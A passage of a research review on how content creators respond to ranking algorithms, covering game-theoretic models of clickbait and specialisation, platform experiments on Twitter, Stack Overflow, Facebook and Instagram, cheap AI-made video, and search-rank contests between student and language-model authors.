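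Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking, as in one of the paper's examples, where viewers fall into many groups with very different tolerances. A creator can realistically target only one group, so the prize is too small to justify much investment. With N such groups, viewers see an average quality of at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. If viewers are all alike, engagement ranking always produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

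To test whether quality and tricks rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used survey responses that Milli's team had collected from 1,730 Twitter users for the audit described earlier. They used an author's apparent anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. Both correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. People may like angry posts because they share the anger, so the same correlation could appear even if angry posts were no better than calm ones.

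The model also assumes that viewers can judge an item before they open it, but clickbait often works because they can't. If viewers discover poor quality only after clicking, a creator can get the click without investing in quality, and the link between quality and tricks should weaken. For platforms that reward clicks, Immorlica and colleagues suggest another reading of the model, in which a disappointed user leaves the platform altogether. That would restore some of the pressure for quality, but more slowly, and it would hurt every creator who loses the user.

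### When creators crowd together and when they specialise

Creators in the clickbait model do not choose a subject. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let them choose both a subject and a level of quality. The platform shows each user the item with the highest match score, and a creator's profit is

profit = number of users won − (size of the item)^β

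An item's size, the overall magnitude of its list of numbers, represents its quality, and the proportions between the numbers represent its genre. The exponent β is at least 1 and determines how steeply costs rise with quality. *Specialisation* means that creators make more than one genre at equilibrium.

Suppose half the users care only about drama and half only about comedy. A film's size is the square root of (drama² + comedy²), and making it costs its size to the power β. A film with one unit of drama and no comedy therefore costs 1, while a film with one unit of each has size √2 and costs 2 to the power β/2, which is 1.41 if β = 1, 2 if β = 2, and 4 if β = 4. When β is below 2, this even blend costs less than two separate films and creators all make it, but when β is above 2, it costs more and they specialise.

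More generally, each item of size 1 or less has a list of its match scores with each user, with every score raised to the power β. An equilibrium with one genre exists if and only if no weighted average of these lists has a larger product of entries than the best single list. In the film example, the even blend's list is (0.71^β, 0.71^β), with a product of 0.5^β. Averaging the drama film's list, (1, 0), with the comedy film's, (0, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25. The blend's product is at least that large only if β is 2 or less.

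If two equal groups have tastes that partly overlap, the threshold for β is 2/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their lists of tastes. It rises from 2 when the tastes have nothing in common to 4 at an angle of 60 degrees, and it is infinite when the tastes are identical. The threshold does not depend on the number of creators, so more competition alone does not produce variety in this model, though it does affect how much each creator invests in quality. When all creators make one genre, competition reduces their profits to zero, but specialised creators can make a profit because there is less competition in each genre.

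In Hron and colleagues' exposure game, how much creators specialise depends on the temperature. The game fixes the size of every item, so creators choose only its topic. At high temperatures, creators who all make the same item for the average user are close to an equilibrium, because none of them can gain much by changing. At low temperatures, creators look for niches and position themselves between their own audience and the nearest competitor. In simulations with film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM, creators had already clustered at a temperature of 1, whether there were 10 or 100 of them.

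Exploration discourages creators from making unusual content, although one might expect it to help by showing such content to more people. With the ranking fixed, a higher temperature does put more niche items in front of users. But it also shows a chess video to many people who dislike chess and hides it from some who love it, so a creator does better with something that everyone finds tolerable.

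Acharya and colleagues also find that higher temperatures make creators more alike. In their engagement game, each creator concentrates on a single feature from the platform's list of numbers. The recommender derives these features mathematically, and they may not correspond to recognisable genres. A better match increases both the chance that a user sees an item and how much they engage with it once they do, so the benefits of concentrating on one feature compound.

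In a simpler case, each user likes only one feature and the platform shows items in proportion to their match scores. Creators then divide roughly in proportion to the number of users who like each feature. If 600 users like cooking and 400 like chess, six of ten creators choose cooking and four choose chess, and each gets the equivalent of 100 users. A chess creator who switched to cooking would share 600 users with six others and get about 86.

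At high temperatures, creators in Hron and colleagues' model all blend features to suit the average user, while those in Acharya and colleagues' model all choose the single most popular feature. This difference comes from how each model limits an item's features, rather than from the difference between exposure and engagement payoffs. Suppose the average user's taste is 0.6 for cooking and 0.4 for chess. Hron and colleagues require the squares of an item's entries to add up to 1, so a creator can combine 0.83 of cooking with 0.55 of chess. This mix scores 0.72 with the average user, while pure cooking scores 0.60. Acharya and colleagues require the entries themselves to add up to no more than 1, so an even mix scores only 0.50, while pure cooking still scores 0.60. Under the same limit, both payoffs would lead creators to almost the same choice at high temperatures.

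Whether creators blend or specialise therefore depends heavily on how easily one item can please two audiences, which the modellers assume rather than measure. That ease probably varies by medium. A joke about cooking can amuse people who never cook, but an explanation of a chess opening is little use to people who don't play.

Creators can also become more alike because they share a tool. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), every creator has access to the same generative AI model. At equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work without it, and its availability distorts the mix of content unless the model was trained perfectly. No payment scheme of the kind the paper studies can remove this distortion. A researcher who saw only the resulting similarity could easily blame the ranking metric.

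### How much to post and how hard to try

The models so far give each creator one item, but real creators also decide how often to post. In Yao, Liao and colleagues' *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024), creators keep the same subject and choose only their output, x. For a single user, creator i's payoff is

xᵢ·exp(b·wᵢ) / [x₁·exp(b·w₁) + … + xₙ·exp(b·wₙ)] − cost of xᵢ

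Here w is the match between creator and user, and b is the inverse temperature, so a larger b means more precise matching. With more than one user, the creator's payoff is the sum of its shares of their attention, minus the cost. Yao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if each additional post costs at least as much as the one before.

For example, take one user and two creators, with match scores of 1 and 0, and let a unit of output cost 1. If b = 0, the platform ignores the match and each creator makes 0.25 units, so total output is 0.50. The user's average match is also 0.50. At b = 1, total output falls to 0.39 and the average match rises to 0.73. At b = 3, total output is 0.09 and the average match is 0.95. Output falls because the well-matched creator wins most of the attention without posting much, and the other has little chance of winning it however much they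 post.

Yao and colleagues proved that, for one user or many with identical tastes, more precise matching always improves the average match but beyond some point reduces total output. They found the same trade-off in simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 users of differing tastes. Adjusting the amount of exploration for each user raised a combined score, user satisfaction plus half of total output, by more than 20% over near-exact matching. The size of the gain depends on that weighting. The best settings used more exploration for less picky users.

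This model fixes each creator's subject, so it cannot be used to test whether exploration makes content more varied. In Hron's model, where creators can change subject, exploration makes their work more alike. A platform that explored more might therefore get more posts but less variety.

Creators also choose how much effort to put into each post. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), each creator has an ability, θ. A creator who makes effort e produces quality θe and receives a payoff of u(X) − e, where X is the attention they get and u(X) is its value to them. If the platform shows viewers everything in their favourite category regardless of quality, creators have no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses and viewers leave.

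A minimum standard solves part of this problem. Suppose the platform shows only items with a quality of at least 6, and that the resulting audience is worth 2 units of effort. A creator with an ability of 6 makes only 1 unit of effort. One with an ability of 3 makes 2 units and just breaks even, and anyone less able gives up. The platform can get more effort from the best creators by offering a larger audience for higher quality, even if that audience includes people with no interest in the subject. These people waste some of their time, but the extra effort benefits viewers who like the subject and makes them willing to sit through more advertisements.

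Chen, Li and Preuss work out which allocation of attention earns the platform the most advertising revenue. If the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes, it gives the least able creators no audience. More able creators reach some or all of the people interested in their category, and the best also reach viewers in other categories, up to the entire platform. A creator just above the ability cutoff gets a substantial audience, because a tiny one would motivate too little effort for the content to be worth anyone's attention. This jump from no audience to a substantial one resembles viral success, but it results from the platform's incentives rather than from chance early votes like those in the music experiment.

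This reasoning holds only if the platform can observe quality. Chen, Li and Preuss argue that platforms do so by testing posts on small groups of viewers and measuring engagement. In the clickbait model, tricks also raise engagement, so the same test would reward them. If a platform offered a huge audience to posts that seemed high-quality, creators might respond mostly by improving their tricks.

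A bigger potential audience can also change who posts. An earlier draft by Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) describes a model by Iyer and Katona in which senders work harder when each message reaches more recipients, but fewer people are willing to be senders. Average effort can therefore rise partly because casual creators leave.

### Assumptions and possible tests

Exposure and engagement games usually assume that creators are rational, know what everyone else is doing and fully control how the platform represents their work. Hron and colleagues consider full control the least realistic of these assumptions, because a creator can change a video's title but does not know how this will change the numbers that the recommender assigns to the video. Hron and colleagues defend the assumptions as a rough approximation for YouTube, where a few popular creators account for most of the traffic, earn money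 from views and have detailed analytics. The defence is less convincing for hobbyists and for people who copy whatever ranked first.

Creators also need the rules to stay the same long enough to learn them. If a platform changes its weights as often as X does, creators' behaviour may never reach the equilibrium for any one set of weights. Viewing habits can change too, as they did after the bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform, though most of these models keep users' tastes fixed.

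Creators may keep changing their strategies even when the rules and audiences are fixed. Acharya and colleagues simulated 360 markets from MovieLens data, with creators taking turns to switch to their best option. When every item had a chance of being seen, all 360 markets reached an equilibrium at temperatures of 0.1 and above. When the platform showed each user only the best match, 269 did. When it chose among the ten best matches at a temperature of 0.1, only 147 did. In the simulated equilibria, low temperatures gave users and creators the highest payoffs, but precise ranking can also leave creators reacting to one another indefinitely. By contrast, several standard learning methods reach the equilibrium of the posting-frequency game, even if creators see only their own results. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) studies how publishers adapt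 over time when they compete for citations in AI-generated answers.

Platforms have the data to check several of these predictions. A platform could increase exploration in one country but not in a similar one. The posting-frequency model predicts that creators in the first country would then post more, and Hron's exposure game predicts that their posts would become more alike. Researchers could test both predictions by counting posts and measuring the similarity of their text or images over the following months. They would need to separate creators who changed their work from those who joined or left the platform.

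When a platform publishes its ranking formula, researchers can test the clickbait model, which predicts that tricks and quality will both increase if publication makes gaming the formula easier. Raters could judge the quality of posts from before and after the release without seeing their like counts. X's release in August 2026 would be a difficult case, because the company had changed its reply weight for friends' posts only a month earlier.

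The proportional split between subjects is easier to check. If creators can move freely between subjects, engagement per creator should be about the same in each. A large and lasting gap would suggest that switching is hard or that creators care about more than engagement. Chen, Li and Preuss also predict that when a platform's advertising becomes more profitable, it will increase its payments to creators and show viewers fewer posts outside their interests. A platform that earns more from each advertisement has more reason to pay creators in cash and save viewers' attention for advertisers.

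## How human creators respond to feedback and ranking changes

In game-theoretic models, creators change their work whenever a different choice would earn them more exposure. Real creators respond less readily. Researchers have tested how creators respond by giving extra attention to randomly chosen people, and by comparing what publishers posted before and after a platform changed its ranking. Extra attention might lead someone to post more, post different things, or stay on a platform they would otherwise have left.

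### How much creators post

The largest experiment took place on Twitter in September 2021. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports on 4.87 million users, a random third of whom had their tweets' ranking scores multiplied by 16 for two weeks. These users did not know about the boost and saw only its effect on their likes, retweets and replies, which averaged 724 in total, compared with 269 in the control group. Over the following two weeks, the boosted users wrote 1.7% more tweets and spent 1% more time on Twitter.

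The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a small number of accounts. Users also differed in how strongly they responded. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra engagement led the average user to spend about 8 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, but the most responsive 1% spent more than two extra minutes. On these estimates, that 1% accounts for about a sixth of the total response. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers than others, but they used Twitter less regularly.

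If people who use a tactic post 1.7% more than everyone else, and this advantage compounds every two weeks, the replicator equation gives a slow spread through posting frequency alone. The tactic would take almost five years to grow from 10% of posts to half. The wooden dogs on Facebook spread to dozens of Pages within months, so copying and new Pages probably mattered much more than successful creators posting more often.

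The experiment boosted less than 1% of Twitter's active users, so it also measured the effect of gaining attention at other people's expense. If Twitter had multiplied everybody's scores by 16, the order of tweets would have stayed the same.

Creators with small audiences seem to respond somewhat more. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analyse a two-week experiment in 2022 on an Asian short-video platform, with 960,401 creators who had fewer than 1,000 followers. A ranking boost gave half of them 266% more exposure. They uploaded 5.9% more videos than the control group and gained almost four times as many new followers. The boosted creators who posted also replied more often to comments on their own videos.

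Hu and colleagues conclude that the boost had a stronger effect on small creators who were already popular. These creators did add more videos than the others, but they already uploaded about 13 times as many. Going by the paper's figures, their output rose by about 3%, compared with 6% for the rest.

The boosted creators' videos received as many likes and comments per view as before, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that quality did not suffer. But a boost also shows videos to people outside their natural audience, who are probably harder to please, so quality could have improved slightly even though the like rate stayed the same.

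Attention can motivate people because it feels like approval, or because a larger audience is useful to them. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received upvotes had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the control group, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

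An upvote on Stack Overflow also raises a question's rank, so more people see it and somebody is more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this visibility explains little of the increase in asking again but a substantial part of the increase in answering. People who got help became more likely to help others. The upvote's effect on asking faded within 12 weeks, while its effect on answering lasted. One upvote was a large reward for newcomers, since it raised the median participant's reputation score by two-thirds.

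Organisations may respond even less than individuals, because posting another link takes them almost no effort. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines more than five million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. The study attributes the fall to Facebook's ranking and rules out a decline in the supply of news, so the publishers apparently kept posting as reactions fell.

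### What creators post

Newspapers often give an article different headlines in print and online, so comparing the two can show how the same newsroom writes with and without a feed in mind. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the two versions for eleven large American newspapers and scored each headline's slant by how closely its phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content. Shen compared the three weeks before the announcement with the three weeks after, and expected the biggest changes in articles with strongly slanted print headlines, because these were the most likely to be political.

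| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between online and print slant, per unit of print slant | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Online slant, per unit of print slant | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Average views per Facebook post | 100,000 | 73,000 |
| Engagements per 1,000 views | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The gap between the online and print headlines of political stories shrank by about 43%. The newspapers did not post less often, and the emotional tone of their headlines did not change. Shen ran the same test on dates without a Facebook announcement and found no similar shift.

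Views fell while engagement per view stayed about the same, so Shen argues that the newspapers were responding to the algorithm rather than to a change in what readers wanted. This is plausible, but Facebook may have started showing the posts to a smaller, more loyal group of readers, who could have kept engagement per view steady even if other people had lost interest.

After the announcement, the online headlines of political stories kept more of the print version's slant, as the second row of the table shows. This was probably just because the newspapers rewrote fewer headlines for the feed, so the results do not show that they became more neutral on Facebook. A small edit can also change a headline's score even when few readers would call the new version more partisan. In one of Shen's examples, the New York Times printed "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", which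 scores zero, but online it wrote "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores as strongly Democratic.

Using a model of readers, newspapers and Facebook, Shen also estimates that removing the algorithm's extra weight on slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. This estimate is much less certain than the before-and-after comparison because it depends on the assumption that newspapers choose their slant to win views and engagement.

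A newsroom can change a headline in minutes, but making more videos takes new skills and equipment. In May 2022 Instagram announced that it would promote video, and at the end of June it said it would turn all videos shorter than 15 minutes into Reels, its short-video format. It partly retreated in late July after users protested. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) covers 23,283 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines from February 2022 to April 2023. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, but the publishers increased the share of their posts with video by only 5% on average. The largest increase came after Instagram's retreat, which suggests that the publishers needed time to learn.

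Audience demand may explain part of both figures. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that users increasingly preferred video, so the publishers may have been following their readers as much as the ranking. Bauer and Soulié answer that engagement with French news videos was not rising before the change. But Instagram changed the feed for every publisher at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The 45% is also partly circular, because promoted posts get more likes by reaching more people.

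People can also learn from feedback which emotions to express. In a 2021 paper, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tracked moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received extra likes and retweets for expressing outrage tended to express more of it in later tweets. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is more common, were less sensitive to this feedback, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

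The Twitter data alone cannot establish that the likes caused the later outrage. A political scandal, for example, could bring angry tweets more likes and also give the people who wrote them more to be angry about the next day. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in simulated Twitter environments, where they controlled the feedback, and got the same result. These experiments had only 240 participants in total, and people may care less about likes from strangers in a study than about likes from their own followers.

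Brady, Rathje and colleagues later retested, in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion*, an earlier finding that political messages spread further when they contain moral and emotional words. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as successful in its entry *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, with an estimated 13% increase in spread. Audiences seem to reward this language, but the replication did not test whether authors learn from the reward.

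An experiment on Reddit provides more direct evidence that rewards affect what people write. Reddit users could pay to give someone's post a Gold award. According to the experiment, which Wachs and colleagues cite, recipients then posted more, and their posts became more similar to the one that had won the award.

What creators learn from feedback also depends on which reactions they can see. Suppose a moderate opinion gets 20 likes and 5 dislikes, while an extreme version gets 25 likes and 60 dislikes. On a platform that shows only likes, the author will think the extreme version did better. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) simulated people who learn from such feedback. Their opinions generally became more extreme when they could not see negative reactions. Twitter data and online experiments supported key parts of the model, but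 the researchers expect a visible dislike count to reduce this effect only under certain conditions.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by showing more posts from friends, family and groups, and less public content that people consumed passively. Shen writes that this substantially reduced the visibility of news. Publishers could try to regain visibility by provoking more discussion, since comments now helped a post rank. SocialNewsDesk's *Facebook*, a vendor's guide for newsrooms, encouraged them to post stories that start conversations, and promised that these would bring readers back to their websites.

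The best-known evidence of how creators responded to Facebook's ranking change comes from internal company documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. In one of them, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative rose from half to 80% after the change, and it blamed the algorithm. The estimate is useful because the team knew why it had changed its posts. But parties that campaign negatively have a reason to blame Facebook, and one team's account cannot show how common the response was.

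In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) analysed 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 American news outlets between 2015 and 2019. Audience engagement significantly affected what outlets covered later, but the effect was much stronger for some outlets and topics than for others. News events could explain part of the link between engagement and later coverage, because a hurricane or an election increases both readers' interest and the amount there is to report.

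The study also covers the years before and after the 2018 change but does not isolate its effect. Facebook changed the feed for everyone when American politics was already becoming more hostile. To measure the effect on tone, researchers would need comparable publishers that depended on Facebook to different degrees, and a record of what each posted elsewhere.

### Who stays

The mix of posts on a platform can also change because some people use it less. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which people shared fewer toxic posts after a change to their feeds. Most of the decrease came from people viewing fewer posts, and a smaller part from a lower probability of sharing toxic ones. This split assumes that all users adjust their behaviour at the same rate. Viewing and sharing of harmless "good morning" greetings followed a similar pattern, so people had probably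 lost interest in the feed more than in toxic content itself.

Positive feedback keeps some people active. On Stack Overflow, upvotes increased the share of users who posted anything in the next four weeks from 36.1% to 38.8%. Wachs and colleagues also cite an experiment on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised editor retention by about 20%. On Twitter, an extra engagement increased a user's active days by only 0.004, partly because more than half of the participants already used Twitter every day.

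Creators can also stay on a platform but produce less. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which other creators reduced their output by 17% to 20% after a star creator left, and most of them cut back without leaving.

Platforms have a short-term reason to neglect the creators who are most likely to give up. About 99% of creators on the platform that Hu and colleagues studied have fewer than 1,000 followers. In a second experiment, the platform removed half of these small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend to some viewers. Those viewers spent 0.33% more time watching, although the most active among them watched slightly less. The test lasted 11 days, too short to show what the platform would lose if discouraged creators stopped posting, including the few who would have become stars.

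None of these experiments measures quitting well. Someone who gets little attention may take months to give up. The Twitter experiment included only people who tweeted during the two-week boost, so it excluded anyone who had already stopped posting because nobody responded.

### Cheap AI video

Creators in the earlier experiments posted only slightly more when they received more attention, perhaps because each extra post still took time. AI tools reduce that time. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, which introduced an AI video tool in its Local Life channel in early 2024. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators adopted the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of the channel's content.

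Shi and colleagues matched 2,497 creators who started using the tool in March 2025 with similar creators who did not use it. Over the next two months, the AI users typically posted about four more videos each, but the two groups received about the same total number of views. In a separate comparison of 47,288 pairs of viewings, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI-made video past a minimum length and 2.7 points less likely to finish it, which explains why the extra videos did not bring more views.

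This is what Shi and colleagues call "scale over preference". AI users make up in volume what their videos lack in appeal. For example, a creator whose ten videos get 100 full views each does as well as one whose 14 AI videos get about 71 each. Shi and colleagues measure the imbalance as

index = ln(S/P)

where S is the supply of AI videos and P is viewers' preference for them, both relative to human-made videos. On most days in April and May 2025, S was more than 1.5 times P.

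The platform's ranking limited the benefit of posting more. AI videos got less exposure than matched human-made videos, and they got most of it sooner after upload. When the supply of AI videos grew, new AI videos tended to get less exposure over the following days. The algorithm held AI videos back more in a version that relied on the reactions of viewers in general than in one that relied on each viewer's own reactions. Viewers' average engagement did not fall as the supply of AI videos grew.

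AI creators were therefore partly competing with each other. One creator can gain by posting more AI videos, but if many do so, each video reaches fewer people. If viewers continue to like AI video less, AI video may settle at a stable share, like the fading tactic in the replicator model, although better video tools could remove that limit.

The creators chose whether to use AI. Shi and colleagues matched them on observable characteristics, but people who adopted the tool may already have been planning to post more. The study also measured views but not hours of work. If an AI video takes a tenth of the time, a creator who gets the same number of views from 14 of them has still saved a lot of effort. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, which gave them unusually good data but also an interest in how well platform algorithms appear to cope.

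### Paying for views

Cheap production matters more when platforms pay creators by views. In 2020, TikTok set up a $200 million fund for American creators and divided it according to their share of views. *After One-Click Video* (2026) cites a well-known creator who said his pay per thousand views fell from roughly 5 cents to 2.5 as more creators joined. With a fixed fund, the rate halves whenever total eligible views double.

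A falling rate per view hurts creators with high costs first. For example, a human-made video might cost $4 of somebody's time and get 100,000 views, while an AI video costs 50 cents and gets 60,000.

| Pay per thousand views | Profit on the human-made video | Profit on the AI video |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 2.5 cents | −$1.50 | $1.00 |

At the lower rate, somebody who makes videos for money would stop making them by hand, even though viewers prefer handmade videos. The same would happen if AI videos took views from other videos and left the total unchanged. The rate would stay at 5 cents, but a human-made video that lost half its views would earn only $2.50 and no longer cover its cost.

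*After One-Click Video* argues that the difficulty of making videos used to filter out careless work before it reached platforms. Now platforms have to find good videos by testing more of them on viewers, which uses up viewers' attention. In the paper's simulations, recommendation can no longer pick out good videos once volume exceeds three to five times its original level. That threshold is not a literal estimate, because the simulated losses of revenue and creators follow illustrative rules.

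Evidence on real payments is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which sharing advertising revenue encouraged people to contribute videos, and another in which financial incentives did not consistently improve quality. Facebook's bonus programme attracted people who made AI images for money, but this does not show how many of the images they would have made without it. A platform could measure the effect of payment on AI-made videos by varying the rate between similar regions and counting the AI-made videos and the people who stopped making videos by hand.

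Most creators earn too little for a lower pay rate to make much difference to them. Even before AI video, about 96.5% of the YouTube creators who wanted to earn money from advertising could not reach the American poverty line, according to a 2018 study cited in *After One-Click Video*. Many presumably continued because they enjoyed making videos or hoped for a larger audience. Pay cuts would mainly affect the small group who make a living from their videos, and newcomers who can make them so cheaply that even a few dollars is worth collecting.

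## Competitions for search rank between human and AI authors

Most clicks go to the top few search results, so someone who sells used car parts, for example, has a reason to keep editing their page until it ranks well. Language models have made this editing almost free. On the live web, it is hard to tell which edits respond to rankings, because pages, searches and ranking rules all change at once. Researchers therefore run small contests with a ranking function they control, at first among students and more recently among AI agents.

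### Editing without knowing the rules

In a typical contest, several authors get the same search query and the same short text about it. Each author edits the text, a ranking function ranks the versions, and everyone sees the ranked texts but not the function. The authors then edit again, and the contest continues for five to 30 rounds.

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues showed why authors in this position would imitate the winner. Their model treats a document as a point on a line, which could represent the number of times a page names the product it sells. Scores peak at one ideal point and fall on either side of it. The competing authors know that there is a single ideal but not where it is. An author gains 1 for ranking first in a round and nothing for any other rank, and loses a tiny amount for editing that grows with the size of the change.

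Suppose three authors start with 2, 5 and 9 mentions, and the page with 5 wins. The ideal number of mentions can't be 2 or less, because then the page with 2 would have won, and it can't be 9 or more, because then the page with 9 would have won. Each losing author moves to the nearest number that could still be the ideal, which is a step towards the winner. In the table, the true ideal is 7, and a page's score drops by 1 for each mention below the ideal and by 3 for each mention above it.

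| Round | Author A | Author B | Author C | Winner | Ideal could still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | B | 3 to 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | B | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | C | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | C | 7 |

Losing authors move their pages towards the last winner's, and winners leave theirs unchanged. After three rounds of edits, the gap between the highest and lowest number has shrunk from seven to one. Raifer and colleagues prove that this strategy is a *minmax regret equilibrium*. An author's regret is the difference between their payoff and the best payoff they could have got had they known the ranking function. The strategy minimises an author's largest possible regret, provided the other authors follow it too.

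This strategy is cautious, and an author with a good guess about the ideal could do better by moving straight to it. The most effective ranking functions also combine many features in ways that have no single peak, although authors who don't know this may still act as if there were one.

Raifer and colleagues then had 52 students play the game for course credit, with 31 queries and eight rounds. In texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, features such as the share of query words and the variety of vocabulary moved towards the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. A classifier with no information about the ranking function also predicted which loser would win next, using only how each text had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. It labelled 88% of texts correctly, compared with 75% for a rule that labelled every text a loser.

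These results don't prove that the students imitated each other. The feature comparison included only texts that went on to win, which must have had features that the ranking function rewarded. They might therefore have resembled earlier winners even if the students had never read those winners. Human raters also judged fewer texts relevant as the contest went on, but imitation was not the only likely cause. From the second round, the ranking function favoured texts that moved away from the starting example, and some students did this by adding irrelevant material.

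Most web pages are meant to rank for more than one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports that this makes it much harder to determine whether an equilibrium exists, even if authors know the ranking function. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes contests in which students still copied past winners, though somewhat less when they could use generative AI tools.

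### Planted winners

A better test of imitation is to rank a text first regardless of its score. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Goren, Kurland and colleagues did this in 150 five-round contests with 100 students. For the query "barbados", for example, they wrote one text about the island's flag and another about tourist activities, and put one of the two first in each contest.

The students' texts became much more similar to the planted text they saw than to the one they didn't see. Students also wrote shorter texts after seeing a very short planted text at the top of the ranking, and less relevant texts after seeing an irrelevant one. They used fewer of the query's words after seeing a top-ranked text without them, although people trying to improve their search rank usually add such words.

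Economists call this pattern *herding*. It can start with an *information cascade*, in which people follow the choices they see others make and disregard what they know. A student who knows a lot about the history of Barbados might leave it out because the top result is about the flag. The next student then sees two texts about the flag and has even more reason to write about it too. In the contests with a planted sub-topic, the texts became substantially less relevant to the broader question over the first three rounds, then recovered slightly.

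A planted winner probably can't mislead authors for long, because they will notice if it stays first while close copies of it rank badly. Goren and colleagues also ran 60 contests without a planted text, in which the ranking function favoured one sub-topic, so texts about it really did rank higher. The students drifted towards that sub-topic somewhat more strongly. A real search engine could have the same effect by accident if its training data favoured some kinds of page, and every author who copied the top result would strengthen the effect.

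### Questions that nobody answers

Search engines usually aim to rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. Under some standard assumptions, this is the best policy for a fixed set of pages. But Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) prove in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that it can be worse than the alternatives once authors respond to the ranking.

Suppose two gardening sites publish one page each. Two-thirds of searchers ask how to plant tomatoes, one-third ask how to store them, and everyone reads only the top result. If both pages cover planting, each ranks first half the time and reaches a third of all searchers. A site that switched to storage would also reach a third, so neither gains by switching, and searchers who ask about storage find nothing. If each page can cover only one topic, no ranking function can rule out this outcome.

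A site could also write one page about both topics. Searchers would have to look for the part they need, so suppose this page is worth 0.9 to them, compared with 1 for a page on a single topic. If the planting page always comes first for planting searches, the mixed page gets only the storage searches. Its author's payoff is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, less than the 0.33 from writing about planting. Now suppose the search engine puts the mixed page first for one planting search in ten. Its author's payoff rises to 0.9 × (1/3 + 1/10 × 2/3) = 0.36, so one of the sites has a reason to write it. The average benefit per search then rises from 0.67 to 0.96, although one planting search in ten gets a slightly worse result.

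Random ranking makes creators more alike in the exposure games described earlier, but it increases variety in these competitions because it specifically helps pages that cover neglected topics.

Gaps can also appear when an author who could cover several topics is slightly better than a rival at the only topic the rival knows well. Suppose readers ask about planting and storage equally often. Author A's pages would be worth 1 on planting and 0.95 on storage, while author B's would be worth 0.95 on planting and almost nothing on storage. If the better page always ranks first, A writes about planting and B has nothing useful to add, for a total of about 1. If A wrote about storage and B about planting, the total would be 1.9. Ben Basat and colleagues show that ranking by quality can lose up to half of the possible benefit in this way. With two authors, tossing a coin between pages of nearly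 equal quality guarantees at least 59% of the possible benefit.

A search engine can also promote results that differ from those already on the list. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) finds a trade-off between the variety of documents this produces and the stability of the competition.

### Language models as authors

A class of students takes weeks to play eight rounds of a contest, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (*CSP*, 2025) built a simulator in which language models write the documents. They ran contests on 30 queries for 30 rounds, with four or five agents per query. All the agents used small open models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's leading systems. For comparison, they used a contest from Mordo, Reinman and colleagues' *Search results diversification in competitive search* (2025), in which four students competed on each of 15 queries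 for seven rounds.

| Authors | Competitors per query | Stage | Different texts per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 | After 7 rounds | 3.8 |
| Llama agents, shown pairs of past texts | 4 | After 7 rounds | 3.75 |
| Llama agents, shown full past rankings | 4 | After 7 rounds | 3.6 |
| Gemma agents, shown full past rankings | 5 | Once the number levelled off | About 2.5 |

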